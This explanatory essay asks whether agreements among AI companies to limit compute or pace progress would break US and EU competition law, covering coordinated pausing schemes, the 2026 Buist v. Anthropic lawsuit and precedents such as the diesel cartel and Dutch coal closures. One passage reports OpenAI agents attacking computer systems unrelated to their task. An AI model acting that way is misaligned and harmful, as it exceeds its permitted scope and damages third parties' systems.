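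Lower courts have sometimes also avoided the per se rule because they had little experience with a kind of agreement. Felstead mentions this possibility, and it is probably the AI companies' best argument for the rule of reason. No American court appears to have ruled on an agreement that limits computing power for safety reasons, with outside inspectors and technical tests. A judge might hesitate to condemn such an agreement without weighing safety. But a judge could also see it as an ordinary output restriction carried out by new means, and the gasoline case suggests that the means don't matter.

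The Court has not become more receptive to good causes as a defense since then. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on the education-related benefits schools could offer them. The NCAA asked for special treatment, arguing that its rules served social purposes beyond commerce. The justices unanimously refused, citing the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases as earlier examples of the same request. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, summarizes the ruling as finding nothing unique enough about college sports to change the ordinary analysis. The companies would be arguing against a recent unanimous decision as well as the one from 1978.

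### An agreement to slow a technology

Unlike these cases, one that the Justice Department brought in January 1969 was about the pace of innovation. The department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls for cars and to install them only on dates they set together. The companies denied this. The case ended later that year in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, with no admission of guilt.

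A settlement does not bind later courts, but the case weakens one defense AI companies might raise, which is that they were limiting only research and future construction rather than anything customers could already buy. The Justice Department took the view that Section 1 also protects competition to develop a technology and bring it to market first.

The AI companies would reply that the car makers allegedly delayed equipment that protected the public, while their own agreement would delay something that might endanger it. That difference is real, but it would have been harder to see at the time, because the car makers had also agreed to share their patents on pollution controls and could present this as a joint effort against smog. A limit on AI capacity would also leave less compute for safety research, so a skeptical judge might be unsure whether the companies were delaying a danger or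 a protection against it.

### Is catastrophic risk different?

The best reply to the engineers' case is that its reasoning about buyers doesn't carry over to AI. The U.S. Supreme Court said that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, because customers can choose among rival offers. A client who wants a bridge to stay up can pay more for a careful engineer. But a business that rents an AI model can't protect itself from a different lab's model by choosing a careful supplier. If a lab loses control of a dangerous system, the harm may fall on people who never bought AI at all, and competition gives labs no way to charge those people for protection. Felstead sees some merit in this argument and thinks a court might look more favorably on monitored pauses that begin when a model fails a test.

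A bridge collapse can also harm people who didn't pay for the bridge, however. The Court recognized that defective products can harm "the public at large" and still said that judges could not protect the public by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges. The trial lawyers lost even though their clients were outsiders to the dispute over pay. The remaining difference is mostly scale. After a bridge collapses, engineers can learn from it and build the next one better, and the victims' families can sue. Neither would be much use after a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity. Someone who takes that possibility seriously has good reason to think the Court did not consider anything like it in its 1978 opinion.

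Even so, a court that accepted the distinction would have to decide how large the risk was and whether the companies' chosen limit was roughly right. A judge would hear from competing experts, probably a year or more after the companies had acted. Congress would find these questions hard too, but it can hold hearings, create an expert agency and change its mind.

In the engineers' case, Harry Blackmun wrote a less strict opinion, joined by William Rehnquist, that left open the possibility that a profession could justify a rule by some benefit other than competition. They still voted against the engineers because the ban was far too broad, applying even when a client had given every engineer full information about the project. A cap on total capacity is open to the same objection, because it would cover harmless computing too. A short halt to the training of one kind of model, after a specific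 test had found a specific danger, would fit the Blackmun opinion much better. But that opinion had only two votes in 1978, and *Alston* gives little reason to think it has more now.

The argument that AI is different is therefore better suited to Congress than to a court. Reasons why ordinary competition might fail to protect the public are good reasons to pass a law, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to accept them as a defense for firms that acted without such a law.

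### Could a limit make AI easier to sell?

The companies might instead argue that safety benefits competition. They could say that people won't buy AI they don't trust, so an agreement that earned their trust could enlarge the market. Courts can consider this kind of argument under the rule of reason. In its strongest version, the companies would invoke the exception from the football case, where some restraints were essential if the product was to be "available at all."

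The strongest version of this argument doesn't fit the facts, because AI companies already sell their models without any such agreement, and in October 2026 Microsoft still had more demand than it could serve. A milder version is plausible but would probably be difficult to prove, judging by the numbers in the example. If distrust made every buyer willing to pay 20 less for a unit of compute, four competing firms would build 48 units instead of 64, and buyers would gain 1,152. If an agreement fully restored trust but held capacity at 40 units, buyers would gain only 800, because the firms would collect the benefit of the restored trust through higher prices. The agreement would leave buyers better off only if distrust lowered what they would pay per unit by more than 30.

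A serious accident could perhaps destroy that much demand, and the companies might argue that they were preventing one. They would need evidence that the accident was likely without the limit and that customers would react that strongly. A cap on chips does not show customers that any particular model is safe, and a plaintiff would also ask why the companies could not earn trust in a less restrictive way, by publishing test results or letting an independent body certify their models.

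### Four ways to pause, applied to compute

The legal risk depends heavily on how firms coordinate. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on it. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models while researchers investigate the danger. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, and Felstead assessed each under Section 1. All four could apply to compute as well as to models.

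The safest private version is voluntary pausing, in which no company promises anything and each responds to public pressure as it sees fit. Applied to compute, this could mean that one lab announces it will rent no more chips for six months and hopes that others follow. Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that really acts alone has little to fear, though it also achieves little. (Whether a series of public announcements could itself amount to an agreement depends on what else the companies do.)

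OpenAI's charter shows how one company's promise can lead to a legally riskier agreement. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI says it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that the promise to stop competing could count as a decision by OpenAI alone. But assisting the project would presumably require its consent, and the charter says OpenAI would work out the details in individual agreements. If OpenAI handed over its chips and stopped training its own models under such an agreement, a court might see an agreement to restrict output. The charter is vague enough that this may never happen.

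In the second version, the companies sign a contract. A contract on compute might limit each company to a set number of H100-equivalents and stop all new deliveries whenever an outside tester found a dangerous capability. Felstead thinks a contract to pause runs a considerable risk of per se condemnation. A compute limit would probably run a greater risk, because it would be much less closely tied to the danger. A pause covers a model that has failed a test, along with similar models, and ends when they are safe enough. A cap on compute would restrict harmless services too, and might last for years.

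In the third version, each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tests everyone's models and tells all the companies to pause when any model fails. For a limit on compute, the auditor would also count chips or read power meters. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, because an independent auditor applying objective tests would give the companies a respectable argument for the rule of reason. But a failure at one company would still stop its rivals from building, much as a direct agreement would. The auditor would also learn each company's construction plans. If competitors saw those plans, they could use them to coordinate prices or expansion, so it would be better for the auditor to report only whether each company had complied.

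The companies could reduce the risk further by making their commitments independent of each other. Each would promise the auditor that it would stop adding compute only if its own model failed a test. The arrangement would then look more like safety certification than a joint reduction in output, although a court could still object if the companies had agreed with each other to sign. The limit would also be weaker, because a lab that failed its test would have to stop while its competitors carried on, and that prospect might discourage labs from signing.

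In the fourth version, a law requires the pause. A company that obeys a legal cap on its compute is not conspiring with anyone, and Felstead concludes that compliance would not violate antitrust law. This is the public cap from the earlier example, and it has the same advantages over a private one. But the protection covers only what the law requires. If the law set a cap of 60 units and the companies privately agreed to stop at 40, they would be in roughly the same position as the oil companies whose program no statute had authorized.

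### Why a workable limit is easy to prove

The versions of the agreement that companies are most likely to keep are also the easiest for a plaintiff to attack, because the commitments, checks and penalties that Felstead considers necessary prove the agreement and its terms. In most cartel cases, plaintiffs have to infer the agreement from emails, meetings and suspicious price changes, but here they would have a signed limit on each company's chips, an inspection schedule and a list of penalties. If the contract also recorded how much each company had planned to build without the limit, that record would help them calculate damages.

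Verification also makes the economic harm more certain. Ordinary cartels often fail because members secretly produce more than their share. By catching companies with undeclared chips, inspectors make the limit more reliable both as a safety measure and as a way to keep prices up.

The companies might be unwise to leave these features out. Written terms and independent inspectors would show that the limit had a purpose beyond profit, and would let an enforcer check whether the companies had also discussed prices. Felstead's argument for the auditor version depends on such independence and objectivity. An informal understanding would leave less evidence of an agreement but also less evidence of good faith, and a court could still infer the agreement from the companies' behavior.

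## When do public promises to slow down amount to an agreement?

AI companies afraid to sign a contract could each announce that they will build less and see whether the others follow. American law lets rivals act alike, even when each knows that the others are watching and all of them profit, but it forbids them to agree to do so. An agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten or made in public. In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an agreement that the companies allegedly made entirely in public. The lawsuit is about the pace of AI progress rather than compute, but a court would ask much the same questions about an agreement to build fewer data centers.

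### Acting alike without agreeing

The owners of two gas stations on the same corner can see each other's prices. Without ever speaking, each may keep prices high because they know the other would match a cut within the hour. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. It is easiest in markets with few sellers who can see what the others are doing. Large data centers are hard to hide, so AI companies can often see when a rival is building one.

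Buyers can be harmed just as much when firms limit capacity without an agreement. If the four firms in the earlier example each settled on 10 units of capacity without communicating, the price would still be 60. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that courts should nevertheless leave such firms alone. He reasoned that a judge can order companies to stop meeting or cancel a contract, but ordering them to ignore their rivals when deciding what to build would force them to run their businesses badly. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that firms choose to go along with one another and that penalties could deter them, but the courts have mostly followed Turner.

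Courts require, in the Supreme Court's words from 1984, "a conscious commitment to a common scheme." Companies can make that commitment without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas theater chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they stop supplying their best films to later-run theaters that charged less than 25 cents. Each copy of the letter listed all eight recipients. A distributor that complied alone would have lost business to the others, yet the distributors adopted much the same restrictions. The Supreme Court found an agreement among them without proof that they had discussed it. It was enough that each went along "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited."

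An AI executive who publishes a proposal for joint restraint, addressed to every major competitor, does something similar to what the theater manager did. But the Court relied on the distributors' changes to their contracts as well as on the letter.

### What a complaint needs

Plaintiffs rarely have proof of an agreement when they sue. They hope to find it in discovery, when each side must hand over its documents. Discovery in an antitrust case can cost a defendant many millions of dollars, so companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid it.

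The Supreme Court made it harder to reach that stage in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Congress had opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, but the big regional companies stayed out of one another's territories, and customers alleged that they had agreed to. One chief executive had said that moving into a neighbor's territory might bring in "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court ruled 7–2 that the complaint should be dismissed. It reasoned that each former monopolist might well have its own reasons to stay in its territory, so their parallel conduct was to be expected even without an agreement. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, not merely conceivable.

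Lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors." Courts have no fixed list, but they commonly ask whether a cartel could work in the market, whether the firms had opportunities to make a deal, and whether their behavior changed abruptly. Courts give particular weight to conduct that would have been against a firm's interest if it were acting alone.

The four-firm example shows why. Each firm has 16 units and earns 256. If one firm cuts to 10 and the others stay at 16, the price rises from 36 to 42, but the firm that cut earns only 220 while the others earn 352 each. It does even worse if its rivals then expand. If all four cut to 10, each earns 400. A cut of this size makes commercial sense only for a firm that expects the others to follow, and a court would want to know where that expectation came from.

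Parallel cuts in capacity may have an innocent explanation. If buyers became willing to pay 30 less for each unit of compute, four competing firms would build 10 units each, the same amount as the cartel, because extra capacity would no longer be profitable. But the price would fall to 30 instead of rising to 60. If the hyperscalers all cut their construction plans in 2027 after several months of falling chip rents, a plaintiff would find it very hard to prove that anything but the market had caused the cuts.

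A safety scare could also lead several labs to slow down without an agreement. In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Every lab learned of the attack at about the same time, and each could have decided independently to be more careful.

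Plaintiffs face a harder test after discovery, when the company can ask the judge to end the case without a trial. They must then produce evidence that tends to rule out independent action. Evidence that fits a conspiracy and ordinary self-interest equally well isn't enough.

### Airline seats and cardboard boxes

The lawsuits most similar to a case about AI capacity involve airlines. After earlier recessions, U.S. airlines added flights as soon as travelers returned, then cut fares to fill them. After 2009 they grew slowly, and their executives repeatedly praised "capacity discipline" on quarterly earnings calls with investors and analysts. When Southwest announced faster growth in 2015 and its share price fell, it told investors it would trim its plans.

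Passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United that year in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*. The four airlines, which carried about 80% of domestic passengers, replied that they were simply avoiding the overexpansion that had bankrupted several carriers. In 2016 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, allowed the case to continue because the executives' remarks, the concentrated market and the break from the airlines' past behavior together made an agreement plausible. Southwest then settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, both denying wrongdoing. Delta and United did not settle, and in 2023 the judge refused to end the case without a trial, ruling that a jury could find a conspiracy but not deciding whether there had been one.

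Another airline case ended differently. On an earnings call in October 2008, an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive about charging for a first checked bag. The chief executive said AirTran had the systems ready but was holding off because Delta, its main rival in Atlanta, had no such fee. Delta announced a $15 fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers alleged that the airlines had conspired over the fee and over cuts in capacity. Their complaint survived the first challenge, but discovery showed that Delta had its own reasons for the fee. It was merging with Northwest, which already charged one, and had to choose a single policy for both airlines. The trial judge ruled for Delta and AirTran, and an appeals court agreed in 2018.

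In *Kleen Products v. Georgia-Pacific* (2018), buyers of containerboard, the material in cardboard boxes, alleged that the leading producers had conspired between 2004 and 2010 to raise prices and limit supply, partly by closing mills and running others below capacity. They pointed to closely matched price announcements, phone calls between executives and trade association meetings. Several producers settled for a total of more than $350 million. Georgia-Pacific and WestRock refused, and the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in their favor. The court reasoned that in a market with few large producers and a standardized product, each could follow the others' moves without any agreement, and that the buyers' evidence did not make a conspiracy more likely than this kind of independent behavior.

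So parallel cuts in capacity, even profitable ones, are weak evidence of an agreement in a concentrated industry. But the rulings are less reassuring for companies than they may seem, because all three cases got past the pleading stage. The containerboard producers that won had spent eight years in court, and others had paid large sums to settle.

### Spending plans on earnings calls

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft tell investors every quarter roughly what they expect to spend on data centers, and their rivals hear the same figures. This alone is not suspicious, because anyone valuing the shares needs to know where the money is going. In late 2026 planned spending was also still rising, which is the opposite of what a conspiracy to limit capacity would aim for.

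The legal risk would depend on what an executive said about other companies. If Microsoft announced that it would spend 20% less next year because some of its servers stood idle, it would be describing its own plan and its own reason. But it might add that it would be comfortable building less as long as the rest of the industry showed the same discipline. Investors would learn little from this, while competitors would learn what Microsoft wanted from them and what it offered in return. If they answered in similar terms on their own calls and then cut their budgets, plaintiffs would have a stronger case than the airline passengers had.

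Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to an enforcement action. In July 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon booklets for newspapers, described on an earnings call how the company would end a price war with its only major rival. Valassis would stop pursuing the rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006 by agreeing not to do it again. Section 1 of the Sherman Act didn't apply because there was no agreement. But the commission also enforces a separate ban on unfair methods of competition, which covers invitations to collude. Customers cannot sue under that law, so the likely result of a rejected offer is an order to stop rather than triple damages.

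It is harder to tell a public promise from an agreement when the motive is safety. A lab that says it will slow down if the others do is making a conditional offer, whatever its reasons. Anthropic had already made such an offer by June 2026. Felstead recounts that it described a credible pause as several well-resourced labs "agreeing to stop under the same conditions." The word "agreeing" could raise antitrust concerns. Anthropic also planned, according to Felstead, to spend the following months talking to other AI companies, among others, about better ways to coordinate.

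### From the July letter to the September lawsuit

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 people had signed by one early count. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the statement as companies, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,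 said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, Axios reported.

The letter was a request to the government, and antitrust law lets competitors petition the government together. The letter committed no company to anything. But John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment saying he hoped labs would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. The protection for petitioning does not cover that step.

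Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, proposes three steps. In the first, each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone. In the second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments seek a wider arrangement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A plaintiff's lawyer would likely cite the essay's argument that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

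Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed, according to an Associated Press story in Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work.

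Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks on how to deal with AI safety problems. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, a Norwegian summary of Bloomberg's report, said Lehane told reporters in Washington that the three companies needed no exemption to coordinate on safety and that it was better to try to work together. The lawsuit followed that Friday.

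### Buist v. Anthropic

The four plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly than they otherwise would have. On their theory, subscribers pay for a service that gets better over time, so slower improvement gives them less for their money. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

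The complaint is unusual for a conspiracy case because it doesn't rely on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they apply this to the events of September: Amodei's essay is the offer, the other executives' replies are the acceptance, and Lehane's remarks are the confirmation. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. If the per se rule applies, they don't need to, because good motives would be no defense.

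Claims Journal reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to a request for an antitrust exemption. They oppose the "shortcut" of companies settling the matter among themselves.

The July letter helps the plaintiffs more than its signatories probably intended. The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. This is close to an admission that slowing down would be against a lab's interest unless its rivals did the same, which is the plus factor courts take most seriously. If the labs later slowed down together and said that each had decided independently, the plaintiffs could use the letter as evidence against them.

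### The waiver request as evidence

The case for intent rests mostly on the request for a waiver. Amodei wrote that some conversations between labs would need one, and the plaintiffs answer that no waiver or exemption exists and that no agency ordered the companies to act. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait, and Lehane confirmed that the talks were already under way. According to Stan, the plaintiffs present this sequence in their complaint as "consciousness of antitrust risk," arguing that the request shows the companies knew they were coordinating and that going ahead without an answer shows intent.

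The argument is weaker than it sounds. Amodei may have been waiting for permission when he asked for it, and his essay treats the legally difficult forms of coordination as still needing government support. The other half of the sequence comes mainly from a different company, OpenAI. Altman and Lehane may have believed that the work they had in mind, such as comparing safety tests, was already lawful, and they would be right about much of it. To connect the two halves, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI went ahead with the same kind of coordination for which Amodei wanted a waiver. The public statements are too vague to settle that.

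A court might also worry that treating a company's question about the law as evidence against it would discourage companies from asking before they act, which they should do when they are unsure.

### What was agreed, and who lost by it?

A contract to slow down would have to specify how much, from when and for how long. None of the September statements did. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress without giving a rate. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed, which could mean anything from "we promise to do this" to "this is a serious problem and we should talk." Rivals can still make an illegal agreement by agreeing to hold back and leaving the details for later, but the vagueness of these statements makes the innocent reading easier to believe.

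The plaintiffs' reliance on public statements adds to this difficulty. In *Interstate Circuit* the Court could compare the distributors' contracts before and after the letter, but *Buist* began six days after Amodei's essay, too soon to tell whether any model was late. The plaintiffs do have Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies were in contact, which is more than the telephone customers had in *Twombly*. Yet talks about safety give companies a chance to agree on pace but do not show that they did. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane named only Anthropic and Google as OpenAI's partners.

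Harm to subscribers may be even harder to prove. The government can prosecute an agreement that never had any effect, but customers seeking damages must show that it caused them a loss. Suppose an agreement delays a better model from January to April. A subscriber's loss is whatever that model would have been worth to them over those three months. An expert would have to estimate when the model would have appeared without the agreement, though developers themselves regularly misjudge their release dates. Delays for technical reasons, or because a lab independently decided to test for longer, wouldn't count. Plaintiffs could more easily get an injunction, which requires only a threat of loss.

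In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a case in the same court that did concern compute, 11 other ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had raised the price of ChatGPT by restricting where OpenAI could get its computing power. In what appears to be the same case, a judge has since dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The case concerned a supplier's terms with one customer, so it has little bearing on agreements among rivals. But it suggests that subscribers can't assume a court will accept their account of how a shortage of compute affected them.

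No court appears to have ruled on the *Buist* complaint as of early December 2026. If a judge allows it to proceed, discovery could turn up the missing details. Minutes of the companies' talks might show that they discussed only how to test models, or that they compared release dates. The companies may also be creating more evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common testing standards would be fairly easy to defend, but a rule about how fast members may advance would supply the definite terms that the plaintiffs now lack.

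None of the statements in this sequence appears to have proposed a limit on compute. The July letter doesn't mention such a limit, Amodei's three steps concern capabilities and safety checks, and Altman and Lehane spoke of safety work. The complaint is about how quickly the companies improve their products rather than compute.

A capacity agreement would give future plaintiffs a simpler case than *Buist*. A limit in chips or megawatts is a definite term, and economists have long estimated how much customers overpay when supply is short. Companies might therefore be wrong to take comfort if *Buist* is dismissed, particularly if the judge dismisses it because nobody could tell what the defendants had promised.

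## Does European competition law leave more room?

European law leaves AI companies a little more room than American law. Firms in Europe can defend even a serious restriction of competition by proving that it does enough good, while an American court would refuse to consider most of that evidence. But the benefits must reach the firms' own customers and make up for the higher prices they pay. A limit on computing power would probably fail that test.

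### Article 101

The basic rule is Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment." An agreement to build fewer data centers would limit investment and production. It would also limit technical development, because labs develop models on the same machines.

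Article 101 also covers "concerted practices," in which firms make no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). European courts, like American courts, protect firms that merely watch each other, although the European rule sounds stricter than the American rule on conspiracy. In 1993 the EU's Court of Justice threw out findings that wood pulp producers had colluded by announcing similar prices in advance. It held that parallel behavior proves collusion only if nothing else plausibly explains it. Labs that separately announced a slowdown could use the same defense.

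Europe's nearest equivalent of the per se rule is the "restriction by object," an agreement so harmful by nature that an enforcer doesn't have to prove its effects. Output limits normally count as restrictions by object, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2008 about an Irish plan to cut beef-processing capacity. The European Commission accepts that a genuine sustainability goal can raise enough doubt about this classification that an enforcer has to examine the effects. That doesn't apply when firms use the goal to disguise a limit on output or innovation. AI companies would have trouble even though they wouldn't be disguising anything, because their agreement is supposed to make people safer by cutting output.

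The main difference from American law is in the third paragraph of Article 101. Any agreement, including a restriction by object, is lawful if the firms can prove all of the following:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
- It doesn't let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

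Firms once had to ask the Commission for this exemption. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they risk fines and lawsuits if they are wrong.

### A cartel that held back clean technology

In July 2021 the Commission fined two car makers for an agreement about the pace of technology. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting urea. For more than five years they colluded not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said they had the technology to do better.

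The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of roughly €727 million because it had reported the cartel. According to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021), the Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel in the same way as price fixing. The Commission cut all the fines by 20% because the theory was new, and AI companies could hardly expect the same discount now.

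The American smog case of 1969 involved similar allegations but ended in a settlement, so the European decision is the stronger precedent against an agreement to slow AI. The labs' reply that they would be delaying a danger rather than a protection helps them somewhat when an enforcer weighs the agreement's benefits. It helps much less at the earlier stage, when the enforcer asks whether rivals have stopped competing on something that matters to buyers.

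The decision also matters to labs that want only common safety standards. They could agree on a minimum that each remained free to exceed, but an agreement not to exceed it would be much the same as what the car makers did.

### Washing machines

The most encouraging precedent for AI companies comes from the appliance industry. In 1997 members of CECED, the European association of appliance makers, agreed to stop making or importing most washing machines in the four least efficient classes, D to G. Firms that together held more than 95% of the market eventually joined. The European Commission approved the agreement in January 2000, although its published decision, *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), is dated 1999.

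The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object. Manufacturers had competed on energy use, and the agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995. Machines in the energy classes below C made up 10–11% of those sold in 1997. Bringing one of them up to class C would add €6.30 to €60 to its production cost, and the upper figure was 11.5% of the average selling price.

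The agreement nevertheless met all four conditions. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months. The Commission also valued the avoided power station pollution at €41 to €61 per ton of carbon dioxide, and concluded that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It considered milder measures, such as information campaigns and an industry-wide target, but thought they would achieve less. Large retailers could have kept ordering the inefficient machines, and shoppers tend to ignore pollution that harms other people. The manufacturers would still compete on price, brand and technical features.

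The European Commission wrote that the environmental gains would have given consumers a fair share of the benefits even if the buyers of washing machines had saved no money themselves. AI companies could make the same argument about a lower risk of catastrophe. But the Commission's decision didn't depend on that reasoning, since buyers did save money.

The agreement also left manufacturers free to make as many washing machines as they liked, and the Commission expected efficient models to replace the ones they withdrew. The AI equivalent would be a promise not to release models that fail a safety test, with no limit on how many safe models each lab could train or how many customers it could serve. A cap on compute is more like an agreement to make fewer washing machines of every kind.

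The manufacturers' way of checking compliance could work for AI, though. Each company sent its sales figures to an independent notary, and competitors saw only the previous year's totals for the market. The Commission found that this exchange did not restrict competition. An auditor could handle chip counts the same way, but the washing machine market was less concentrated. With only five leading labs, each might be able to infer a good deal about the others from a total.

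### Five coal plants

In 2013 Dutch electricity producers planned to close five coal-fired power plants early as part of a national energy accord among employers, unions, environmental groups and the government. The plants had a combined capacity of about 2,700 megawatts, roughly 10% of the Dutch total. This plan is much closer to a compute limit than the washing machine agreement was, because rivals would have withdrawn capacity together for the public's benefit.

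The producers' trade association asked the Dutch competition authority, ACM, for its view. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* estimates that the closures would raise wholesale electricity prices by an average of 0.9% between 2016 and 2021, costing users €75 million a year. ACM valued the cleaner air at about €30 million a year. The table shows how ACM calculated that total.

| Pollutant | Yearly reduction | Value per kilogram | Yearly benefit |
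|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Total | | | €29.3 million |

The cost was more than twice the benefit, so ACM concluded that the deal would harm consumers on balance. Its informal opinion left some legal questions open. European Law Blog's *Sustainable Competition law; Competition Law Kills Coal Closure Plan, Or Does It?* (2013) complained that the opinion did not make clear whether ACM considered the plan a restriction by object.

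The table omits the largest environmental effect. The plants' carbon dioxide emissions would have fallen by 4.7 million tons a year, but the EU caps total emissions from power plants and lets companies trade permits, so ACM reasoned that other firms would buy the unused permits and emit the same amount elsewhere. At the values the Commission had used for washing machines, a net reduction of that size would have been worth €193 million to €287 million a year. Counting even a fairly modest share of that as a benefit to Dutch users would have reversed the result.

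AI companies would face the same objection. If they declined to buy chips and other developers bought them instead, their limit would move the danger elsewhere without reducing it. A regulator would want to know how much the world's compute would fall, rather than how much the signatories had given up. (If outsiders replaced the missing capacity, prices would also rise less, so the agreement would do less harm as well as less good.)

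ACM rejected other arguments that AI companies might make. The producers said they had too much capacity and poor profits, but ACM answered that prices would rise anyway. The producers also said they would commit to offshore wind farms only if the closures went ahead, but ACM refused to count the wind farms because it saw no direct causal link between them and the closures. It would presumably be just as skeptical of labs that promised to spend more on safety research if they could limit capacity together.

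The government had the plants closed anyway, so the forecast could be checked. *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market*, a master's thesis by Noviello and Tey (2021), compared Dutch electricity prices before and after the closures, allowing for fuel costs, weather and the price of emission permits. Contrary to ACM's forecast, prices were lower after the closures. But the thesis had no comparison group, so something else may have pushed prices down, as Noviello and Tey acknowledge.

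By mid-2018 the Dutch government had changed how it valued pollution. By their recalculation, the reductions that ACM had valued at €30 million a year would have been worth about €135 million, even without counting carbon dioxide. On ACM's own estimate of the cost, the agreement would then have passed. If the value of familiar pollutants could change this much in five years, companies would struggle to defend any single figure for the danger from a unit of compute. Uncertainty would also count against them. In the coal case, ACM said that it could not interpret uncertainty in the companies' favor, because they had to prove that they qualified.

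### Benefits to people who are not customers

ACM's opinion drew a lot of criticism, partly because it ignored benefits to people who didn't buy Dutch electricity. Henk Don, a member of ACM's board, replied in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that ACM had not carried out a full analysis of what was good for society. He argued that the conditions for an exemption exist to stop producers from choosing a public interest for themselves and harming their customers in its name. He considered compensating customers' losses with other people's gains a political decision and left it to the government. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the engineers much the same answer in 1978.

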